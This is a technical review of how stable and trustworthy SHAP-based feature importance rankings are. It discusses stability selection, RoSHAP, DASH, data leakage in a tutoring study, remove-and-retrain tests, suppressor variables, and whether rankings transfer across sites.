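Meinshausen and Bühlmann, in *Stability Selection* (2010), repeatedly draw half the rows, run a selection method such as the lasso on them, and keep the features that it selects in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs. If the method selects $q$ of $p$ features per run on average, the expected number of irrelevant features kept is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

With 1,000 features, 20 selected per run and a threshold of 90%, the limit is 0.5. The result assumes that the irrelevant features are all equally likely to be selected and that the method does no worse than random guessing.

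Stability selection produces a set of features, not a ranking by importance. Caraker and colleagues point out that it combines yes-or-no selections, whereas their method combines scores. Correlated features can also split the selections between them. If the lasso selects B in half the runs and C in the other half, neither is selected in 90% of runs, even though every run selects one of them. Counting the runs that select any member of a correlated group avoids this problem.

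#### RoSHAP

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, retrain a model on many bootstrap samples and score each feature by how large and how steady its attributions are. In each run, they add up a feature's absolute SHAP values over the rows left out of that sample. The score is then

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all the totals. The fraction equals the median multiplied by the ratio of signal to noise, $m_j/s_j$.

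For the five folds of the running example, the rule gives 10.1 for A, 1.34 for B, .68 for C and .31 for D. The order is unchanged, but the scores no longer measure importance alone. A new feature with a median of .14 and a standard deviation of .01 would score 1.96, above B and C, although it is only about half as important on average. The rule lowers the scores of B and C because credit shifts between them from fold to fold. That may suit an analyst looking for dependable predictors, but it is misleading in a report on what the models use most.

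Xiang and colleagues tested RoSHAP on simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, ten of which carried a signal. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, eight of the ten ranked in the top 12 and the lowest ranked 85th. With ten runs, eight again ranked in the top 12, but the lowest ranked 317th. For a single SHAP run, they count four signals in the top 12, though their table shows a fifth in 12th place.

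The single run is a weak comparison. It gave no importance to the strongest signal, which was active in all 1,000 bootstrap models, so it was either very unlucky or different in some other way. Xiang and colleagues did not compare RoSHAP with a plain average of the same 1,000 runs, so the simulation suggests that repeated training helps but gives no evidence that the scoring rule does.

The justification given for using as few as ten runs is a proof that the totals are approximately normal. The proof assumes that a feature's attributions on different rows are independent, but one model produces all the attributions in a run. If that model ignores a feature, the feature's attribution is zero on every row. One of the weaker signals had a total of zero in 37% of the runs.

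On real data, Xiang and colleagues mostly checked how well models predict when they use only the top-ranked features. On 6,598 records of molecules, the features RoSHAP selected worked about as well as those selected by other methods. In data on 72 leukemia patients, three splits gave three different sets of top genes, although all three models classified their test patients perfectly. Xiang and colleagues did not test whether a second set of patients would give the same RoSHAP ranking.

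### DASH

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which Caraker and colleagues introduce in *First-Mover Bias*, averages attributions over models that deliberately differ in their settings. It has five steps:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with random settings. Tree depth ranges from 3 to 12, for example, and the columns available to each tree range from 10% to 50%.
2. Keep the models whose validation score is close to the best, within 5% on real data.
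3. Choose up to 30 models that use the features differently. Start with the most accurate model, then keep adding the one least similar to any already chosen, and stop early if the remaining models are too similar.
4. Compute SHAP values for the chosen models on rows set aside for this purpose, and average them row by row.
5. Measure how much each feature's attributions vary between the models.

The low share of columns in step 1 matters most for correlated features. If B is not among a tree's columns, the tree has to use C instead, so different models rely on different members of the group.

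Caraker and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows with ten groups of five features. They repeated each method 50 times on new data and defined stability as the average Spearman correlation between the resulting rankings. These are the results for a correlation of .9 within groups:

| Method | Models averaged | Stability | Overlap of top five | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One very large model | 1 | .938 | .43 | .733 |
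| Best of 30 tuned models | 1 | .958 | .55 | .613 |
| New seeds, same settings | 30 | .977 | .92 | .576 |
| DASH | About 12 | .977 | .86 | .591 |

Averaging improved the overall correlation only slightly, from .958 to .977, but greatly improved agreement on the top five features. Plain reseeding was as stable as DASH, and the difference between them on the top five was not statistically significant. Choosing 30 models at random from those that passed the accuracy filter gave a correlation of .976, so the search for diverse models in step 3 added almost nothing to stability, though it did spread importance slightly more evenly within groups.

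#### Results on real data

| Data | Best tuned model | New seeds | DASH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | .376 | .862 | .925 |
| Superconductors | .840 | .924 | .964 |
| California housing | .969 | .977 | .978 |

On the breast cancer data, reseeding alone accounted for almost 90% of the improvement. On the superconductor data, averaging the most accurate models, regardless of their diversity, reached .976, higher than DASH.

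In these experiments, Caraker and colleagues retrained on the same rows every time. A stability of .925 therefore means that the ranking depends little on the seeds and the randomly chosen settings. It doesn't show how much the ranking would change with new patients.

A formula from educational testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, helps explain the size of the improvement. If two single models have a correlation of $r$, then two averages of $n$ independent models should have a correlation of about

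$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Starting from .376, the formula gives .88 for 12 models and .95 for 30. DASH's .925 is in that range, so averaging alone could produce most of the improvement. In the simulation, the formula predicts .996 for 12 models, but DASH reached only .977. Each repetition of the simulation used new data, which all the models in an average shared.

Caraker and colleagues confirmed this by crossing seven simulated data sets with seven seeds. Compared with the best tuned model, DASH reduced the sum of squares due to the seed by 86%, from .636 to .089. (The 60% reduction they report is in the seed's share of the total.) The sum of squares due to the data fell by only 31%, from .588 to .405, and made up about three quarters of the remaining total.

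#### When the extra steps help

DASH had a clearer advantage when the outcome depended on squares and products of the features. At a correlation of .9, stability was .811 for the best tuned model, .857 for reseeding and .887 for DASH. At a correlation of .5, the three were within .01 of each other. Caraker and colleagues suggest that models with different settings and columns use different interactions, and that reseeding cannot produce this variety because it keeps the settings fixed.

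Varying the settings also changes what the ranking measures. If an analyst always trains trees of depth 6 on all the columns, averaging over models with mixed depths and column shares may give different scores than averaging over models with the analyst's usual settings. Reseeding reflects that analyst's training procedure more closely, while DASH reflects a broad family of accurate models. Neither replaces the attributions of the deployed model, and Caraker and colleagues present DASH as an audit to run alongside it.

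The instability measure in step 5 divides the spread of a feature's SHAP values between models by the feature's importance, so it exaggerates the instability of weak features, as the coefficient of variation does. In the simulations, its rank correlation with true importance was about −.99, so it mostly repeats the importance ranking in reverse, although Caraker and colleagues regard the correlation as evidence that the measure works. Pairwise flip rates are more useful for finding features that swap places in the ranking.

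### Averaging models or averaging explanations

An analyst with 30 models can explain each one and average the explanations, or average the models' predictions and explain the ensemble. Caraker and colleagues favor averaging explanations. They cite a 2025 paper by Paillard and colleagues for the opposite view, and argue that their own experiments are evidence against it. But the "ensemble" in those experiments is a single boosted model with 2,000 trees. They did not compare DASH with an average of independently trained models.

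With a shared background sample, the two methods give the same signed SHAP values. As *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes, this follows from the linearity of Shapley values.

DASH averages signed values in step 4, so it already explains an ensemble. However, Caraker and colleagues define DASH in *The Attribution Impossibility* as the average of each model's mean absolute attributions. The two versions can rank features differently.

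Janizek, Dincer and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response*, found that ensembles improve SHAP rankings. They built 240 data sets in which the relevant features were known, some by combining gene activity from leukemia patients with artificial outcomes, and counted how many of those features appeared near the top of each ranking. On the hardest data sets, ensembles ranked more relevant features near the top than single models did, and their results varied less. Choosing the most accurate model was not a good substitute, because among models of the same type trained on different bootstrap samples, accuracy was not significantly related to the number of relevant features near the top.

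They then explained an ensemble of 100 XGBoost models that predicted how well pairs of drugs work together against leukemia cells from 285 patients. They kept adding models until the attributions stopped changing, so the ensemble was large enough for those patients' data. The experiments compare ensembles with single models, so they are not evidence for either side of the dispute.

#### Measures based on prediction error

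The choice can greatly affect permutation importance and other measures based on prediction error. Suppose the outcome is .6A + .5B + .5C plus noise. All three features have variance 1, A is independent of B and C, and B and C have a correlation of .98. Half the models predict .6A + B and the other half predict .6A + C. The averaged model predicts .6A + .5B + .5C, which is the best possible prediction.

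| Measure and method | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation importance, averaged over the models | .72 | .99 | .99 |
| Permutation importance of the averaged model | .72 | .50 | .50 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, either method | .48 | .40 | .40 |

Averaging the explanations ranks B and C above A, while averaging the models ranks them below A. The first ranking describes the average reliance of individual models on each input. The second describes the best predictor, so it is the better choice if the goal is to describe the population.

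Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, make a general case for averaging models when the target is the population. Their main example is leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, which measures how much the prediction error rises when the analyst removes a feature and retrains. They show that the error in a LOCO score is

$$\hat\psi_j-\psi_j=\mathcal E_{-j}-\mathcal E+\text{noise from the finite test set}$$

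Here $\mathcal E$ is how much worse the trained model predicts than the best possible model, and $\mathcal E_{-j}$ is the same quantity without feature $j$. Averaging the predictions of many models reduces both terms because the combined model predicts better, while averaging their scores leaves both terms at their usual size.

For squared error, Paillard and colleagues derive that averaging $B$ models multiplies the error by $r+(1-r)/B$, where $r$ is the correlation between the models' outputs. With ten models and a correlation of .5, the factor is .55. But averaging reduces a model's variance and not its bias, so the formula holds only if the models with and without feature $j$ are equally biased, a condition they overlook in their proof.

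Experiments by Paillard and colleagues support the argument for LOCO. They trained neural networks on 512 rows from each of three artificial functions with 20 features, and repeated this with 100 seeds. Averaging the models gave more accurate scores, better separation of relevant from irrelevant features, and more consistent rankings across cross-validation folds. In some cases, averaging the explanations produced scores that varied less but were less accurate because they were biased.

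They found much smaller differences for permutation importance, but the features in their three main tests were independent or had a correlation of only .3, and their theory for permutation importance excludes extremely strong dependence between features. Their results therefore don't necessarily conflict with the example of A, B and C, where B and C have a correlation of .98. Shuffling B in that example creates combinations of B and C that never occur in the data, and models that agree on real rows can disagree completely on those combinations.

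Paillard and colleagues also used ten boosted models with widely varying settings to predict body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study. The ensemble explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. When they applied LOCO to the ensemble, two proteins with a known role in insulin regulation had clearly positive scores. When they averaged the individual models' scores instead, the error bars largely overlapped zero.

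This result is biologically plausible, but nobody knows the true importance of these proteins. The individual models were also much less accurate than the ensemble, and averaging should help most in that case. The advantage would probably be smaller with 30 well-tuned models that differ only in their seeds.

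## Checking whether a consistent ranking is correct

A ranking can be consistent across folds and still be wrong. Ranking the inputs alphabetically, for instance, gives the same order in every fold. Real attribution methods depend on the model, but an error that enters the data before the split affects every fold and can distort their rankings in the same way.

Whether a ranking is correct depends on whether it is meant to describe a model or the population. A ranking describes a model correctly if it matches how much that model relies on each feature. If the model learned from faulty data, the same ranking can still be quite wrong about the population.

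### The knowledge-tracing study

Padi and colleagues had to withdraw a finding for this reason. They used records from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform, to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly, which is called knowledge tracing. Their 2012 data set covers 18,022 students, and their 2009 data set covers 2,062. The 13 features describe the difficulty of the problem and skill, the student's earlier accuracy, response times, the time since earlier practice, and the position in the sequence of work. The XGBoost models had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of .777 on the 2012 data and .786 on the 2009 data, where guessing would give .5.

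They split the students five times for each of three seeds and compared the TreeSHAP rankings between splits:

| Agreement between splits | 2012 | 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spearman, path-dependent TreeSHAP | 1.000 | .994 |
| Spearman, TreeSHAP with a background sample | .992 | .996 |
| Top-five overlap, path-dependent | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Top-five overlap, with a background sample | 1.000 | .956 |

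The average overlap of .956 was taken over 30 pairs of splits. The lowest overlap was .667, which means that two lists shared four of their five features. Four such pairs, with the other 26 identical, would produce that average. The swap was probably between recent accuracy and skill difficulty, whose average scores under that version were .189 and .151.

Padi and colleagues use the word "folds" for overlapping random subsamples. Each split shuffles all the students and assigns 70% to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing, so a student can be in several test sets or in none. The number that controls each shuffle is the seed plus the split's index, so seeds 0, 1 and 2 with five splits each produce only seven different divisions of the students, not fifteen. The models also used every row and column for every tree, so XGBoost's own seed had no effect. The near-perfect agreement between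 seeds (.996 to 1.000) is therefore mostly between averages over the same trained models.

The first version of the study calculated 95% intervals for accuracy as if the fifteen runs were independent, and some were as narrow as ±.001. The revised version instead pools the held-out predictions within each seed, draws students with replacement 1,000 times, and recalculates the AUC each time. Drawing whole students keeps each student's related answers together. The resulting intervals are .775 to .779 for 2012 and .779 to .792 for 2009. They still leave out some uncertainty because the procedure does not retrain the models.

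### Leaks that repeat in every fold

The first version also reported that recent practice and its spacing dominated the 2009 ranking but not the 2012 one. This difference came from a fault in the 2009 file, which recorded a student's answer once per skill when a problem involved several skills. Of the file's 459,208 rows with a skill label, 176,103 were such copies.

One feature was the student's accuracy over the last ten rows. For a copied row, those ten rows included another copy of the same answer, so the feature partly contained the outcome it was supposed to predict. This feature alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of .965 on the copies, compared with .674 on first copies.

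Splitting by student could not prevent this leak, because all the copies of an answer belong to one student and stay together. The feature was as informative on held-out rows as on training rows, so the leak also raised held-out accuracy. After Padi and colleagues rebuilt the file with one row per answer, the feature's mean absolute attribution fell from 1.384 to .213, and its rank fell from first to fifth. Problem difficulty now ranked first in both data sets. The researchers had classed recent accuracy as a measure of spacing, so they withdrew the contrast between the data sets and the advice about spaced review that they had drawn from it.

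A second error came from how they first encoded difficulty. To keep a row's own answer out of its features, they gave each row the average of the other answers on the same skill. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A row with a wrong answer then gets 70/99, or .707, and a row with a correct answer gets 69/99, or .697. A tree can split between the two values and recover the outcome exactly. Held-out rows all get .70, so that split is useless for predicting them.

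Skill difficulty took about 36% of the total attribution, and the AUC fell from about .77 to .63. TreeSHAP correctly showed that the model relied on this feature, but the leak had made the model itself faulty. Unlike the duplicated rows, this leak lowered held-out accuracy, so the low AUC could have revealed it, but a test that removes highly ranked features exposed it instead. Removing these features should make predictions worse if the ranking is good, whereas removing a feature that misleads the model on new students should improve them.

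*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, by Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), measured how deliberate leaks affected feature weights. They predicted age, attention problems and reasoning scores from brain scans in four data sets, the largest with almost 8,000 young people. They averaged a linear model's weights over five folds, then correlated the averages with the weights from an analysis without leaks.

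| Leak | Change in accuracy (correlation with the true outcome) | Median correlation with the clean weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting features on all the rows | +.02 to +.52 | .39 to .72 |
| Duplicating 20% of the participants | +.04 to +.29 | .74 to .93 |
| Letting families span training and test sets | .00 to +.02 | .79 to .94 |

Leaks distorted the results most when there was little real signal. In one data set, the clean analysis could not predict attention problems (a correlation of .01), but selecting features on all the rows raised the correlation to .48. The family leak barely changed accuracy, but the weights still changed somewhat. Part of that change may come from dividing the participants differently.

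Selecting features on all the rows also makes the folds look more consistent. Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that the leaky analysis uses the same features in every fold, while the clean one selects them again in each fold. An analyst who compared the two by how much the selected features overlap would therefore prefer the leaky one. Repeating cross-validation and taking the median reduced the effects of most leaks, but not those of leaky feature selection or duplicated participants.

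### Removing features and retraining

The removal test of Padi and colleagues ranks the features on the validation students, deletes the top $k$ columns, trains a new model on the remaining columns, and measures its AUC on the test students. If the ranking is good, this should hurt more than deleting $k$ columns at random. They also tried two rival rankings, permutation importance and split gain, which adds up how much each feature's splits improve the model's fit in training. Lower values in this table mean that the ranking found features that were harder to do without:

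| Data and features removed | SHAP | Split gain | Permutation | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012, top 1 | .733 | .733 | .733 | .767 |
| 2012, top 5 | .647 | .647 | .668 | .750 |
| 2012, top 9 | .568 | .596 | .568 | .688 |
| 2009, top 1 | .763 | .784 | .763 | .780 |
| 2009, top 5 | .693 | .693 | .705 | .762 |
| 2009, top 9 | .594 | .594 | .598 | .710 |

SHAP beat random removal for every number of features tested. With one feature removed, the gap was only about twice the standard deviation between random draws, so the evidence comes mainly from the tests that removed more features. Split gain and permutation importance did about as well as SHAP overall, and permutation importance did clearly better with seven features removed from the 2012 data (.586 against .632). Padi and colleagues conclude that a reasonable ranking passes the test, not that SHAP is uniquely faithful.

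Random removal is a weak baseline, so also comparing against other rankings makes the test much more informative. But the result at each $k$ depends only on which features are removed, so two rankings with the same top five in different orders get the same result at $k=5$. This explains many of the ties in the table.

Redundant features also make the results harder to interpret. In the 2012 data, the second, third and fourth features all measure the student's earlier accuracy. Removing the second and third lowered the AUC by only .018, from .733 to .715. Removing the fourth and fifth then lowered it by .068. Removing only the fifth, response time, lowers the AUC by just .006, so most of the .068 drop probably came from losing the last good measure of earlier accuracy. A small loss at one step therefore does not mean that the ranking put an unimportant feature too high. Removing whole groups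 of related features, as Padi and colleagues also did, partly avoids this problem.

The cost can be considerable. Their removal tests took 1,350 retrained models per data set, although small tree models train quickly.

### Why retrain?

The method comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018). Replacing a feature with a constant gives the model inputs unlike its training data, which alone may lower its accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than the lost information.

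Another test used a deliberately reversed ranking on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly even though the first ones removed were useless, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features were removed.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes, however, that remove-and-retrain concerns which variables matter to accuracy, not to a particular prediction. If B and C are near-duplicates and the deployed model uses only B, a model retrained without B will switch to C and lose almost no accuracy. To check a ranking of the deployed model's inputs, the analyst should alter those inputs without retraining and keep the replacement values realistic.

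Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, did this with six kinds of model that predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by surface. Replacing the top five SHAP features with their training means changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. Because most of the features were yes-or-no indicators, which cannot actually take their mean value, Balfaqih and Arief repeated the test with values drawn at random from each column. The result was similar (19.3 against 5.9 points).

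So the rankings were reasonably faithful to their own models. But the top-five lists from different kinds of model had an average overlap of only .44, even though the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. A ranking that is faithful to one model can therefore differ from the rankings of other models that are about as accurate.

A ranking that ignores the model can also score well on the retraining test. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with two independent coin flips, where the outcome equals the first. Suppose that half the attributions are correct for a model that relies on the first coin, and half are correct for a model that relies on the second. Removing the top feature then leaves the first coin in place half the time, and in those cases the retrained model can predict perfectly. If a fixed ranking always puts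 the first coin on top, the test removes that coin every time, so the fixed ranking gets a better score even though it contains no information about any model. This is a serious fault when the ranking is meant to describe a model, though the fixed ranking happens to be correct as a description of the population.

Tests that remove different features from different rows, as they usually do with images and text, have a further problem. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that if the true label helped to choose the features, the choice itself can reveal the label. Deleting whole columns, as Padi and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

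### Checks with a known answer

Other checks create a situation in which the analyst knows what the ranking should look like:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome generated from the real features by a known formula | Whether the pipeline recovers a known order at this sample size | Faults in the real outcome |
| Shuffled labels | Importance or accuracy that arises without any signal | Leaks that the shuffling destroys |
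| Added noise feature | Which features score no better than noise | Errors among the strong features |
| Each feature's own AUC | Features that contain the outcome | Leaks spread over several features |

For the first check, the analyst keeps the real input columns, with their correlations, and replaces the outcome with one calculated from a known formula. If the formula gives B twice the effect of C but the pipeline ranks them equally, the analyst cannot expect it to separate them in the real data.

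Generated data can also expose suppressor variables. Suppose a disease depends on body weight, but the clinic weighs patients in their clothes and records the weight of the clothes separately. A good model subtracts the clothes' weight from the total, so the clothes' weight gets a large attribution even though it has nothing to do with the disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyzes a similar example with two features. The first is the signal plus a disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone. If the signal is 1 or −1 and the disturbance is standard normal, the ideal linear model gives the features mean absolute SHAP values of 1.17 and 0.80, so the second feature gets 41% of the importance in every fold.

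According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), many popular attribution methods behave this way. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the outcome. That requirement is sensible for someone looking for risk factors, but it seems too strict for ranking the inputs a model uses, because the model does use the weight of the clothes. A removal test won't detect the problem, because the model gets worse without the suppressor. Comparing each feature individually with the outcome will detect it, although features that matter only in combination can also look unrelated to the outcome.

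Shuffling the labels breaks the link between features and outcome, so held-out accuracy should drop to chance. The analyst has to shuffle before any step that uses the labels, such as feature selection or target encoding, or the check will miss leaks in that step. Even then, the check might have missed the duplicated answers, because shuffling each row separately would have given the copies different labels and removed the leak along with the signal. Mean absolute SHAP values will not fall to zero, because a flexible model partly fits the shuffled labels, so the useful comparison is between the real and shuffled rankings. If they are similar, the order comes from something other than the outcome. Jethani and colleagues mention earlier work in which randomizing the training labels hardly changed the explanations from some gradient-based methods.

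A noise feature should resemble the features it is compared with. Trees have more places to split a continuous column than a yes-or-no column, so continuous noise can score higher than a yes-or-no feature with a weak but real signal. Using a shuffled copy of an existing column as the noise feature avoids this problem. In the running example, D ranks last in every fold with a mean of .070. If a shuffled copy of D also scored about .07, D's consistent last place would mean only that the other three features are stronger.

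Checking each feature's own AUC takes almost no computing time. Padi and colleagues say this check exposed the duplicated answers. On the rebuilt 2009 data, no single feature had an AUC above .697. The removal test had also shown a sign of the problem, because on the faulty data the AUC rose from .805 to .817 when they removed a second feature.

### Data from another year or site

Every fold comes from the same sample, so even a consistent ranking may hold only for where and when that sample was collected. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026), in *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, tested this on maize trials. They scored 16 measures of weather, soil and crop conditions using five years of data, then scored them again using only the following year. Each set of scores combined regression coefficients with weights from SHAP. They compared the two sets by cosine similarity, which is 1 for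 identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

The scores for average yield stayed similar over five years (median similarity .83), but the scores for how yield varied with the plants' genetics did not (median .30). From 2020 to 2023, resampling the data within one period produced genetic scores with similarities of .77 to .95, but their similarity to the next year's scores was only .01 to .36. Random splits that mixed the years gave a similarity of .51, so ordinary cross-validation would have overstated how general the scores were.

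The same kind of genetic scores did not fail for grain moisture, where their median similarity was .86. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the 2024 test had only 22 combinations of place and year. Cosine similarity can also overstate how well two rankings agree. In 2024 the scores for average yield had a similarity of .81, but the Spearman correlation between the two importance rankings was only .39.

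In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 4,300 matches from Europe's top five leagues, then changed only which matches they explained. The importance ranking was consistent among the professional leagues but changed substantially for 17 matches of a Taiwanese university team. Tsai and colleagues suggest that this reflects a less settled structure in university football. However, the models were not trained on university matches, and the study does not report how well they predicted them. The result shows that the ranking depends on which matches the analyst explains, but it is weaker evidence about what wins university matches.

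The most direct test of the ranking is to train a separate model on data from a new site and compare the two rankings. If the site has too little data for that, the analyst can check whether the original model predicts well there. Its accuracy will often fall if the original file contains a leak that the new data do not.

### Explaining one case

Averaging over thousands of rows can make a global ranking stable even when the attributions on single rows are not. Suppose the difference between two features' attributions on one row averages .05 across retrained models, with a standard deviation of .10. Their order on that row reverses in about 31% of models. If retraining affects 5,000 rows independently, the difference between the two features' global averages has a standard deviation of only .0014, so a global gap of .05 almost never reverses. In practice, the changes are partly shared between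 rows, so the global ranking is less stable than in this example.

Padi and colleagues tested only global rankings, and they warn readers not to treat their three examples of individual students as validated. In one example, the student had answered all 21 test questions wrong, and the model gave an 11% chance of a correct answer. The two largest attributions were −1.254 for recent accuracy and −1.221 for accuracy on the skill. A shift of .04 in one of them would be enough to change the main reason that a teacher sees.

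Hwang and colleagues give an example in which two runs of SHAP produced completely different reasons for the same model's confident rejection of a loan applicant. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) also found large differences in attributions between neural networks that differed only in their initial weights or in a single training row.

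An analyst who has to explain individual decisions should therefore repeat each explanation, first on the same model and then on retrained ones. This includes explanations of confident predictions, which Hwang and colleagues also found to be unstable in some cases.

### Importance and cause

In the tutoring data, a long response time lowers the predicted chance of a correct answer. Telling students to hurry would probably not help them, because a difficult question can cause both the delay and the mistake. Difficult questions appear in every fold, so response time stays important however often the analyst retrains. The removal test also doesn't show whether answering faster would help, because it takes information away from the model without changing the students' behavior.

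Balfaqih and Arief found that shipments to Nigeria pushed their model's predictions toward air transport and shipments to Zambia pushed them toward surface transport. They suggest port congestion and established road corridors as explanations, but state that the SHAP values don't support causal claims. Attributions for a single case don't support them either. If SHAP attributes a loan applicant's rejection mainly to low savings, the applicant may learn how the model reached its output, but not whether saving more would make them more likely to repay.

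Finding out whether spaced practice improves students' answers requires varying the spacing, ideally at random, and comparing the results. A stable ranking can help researchers decide which experiment to run first.
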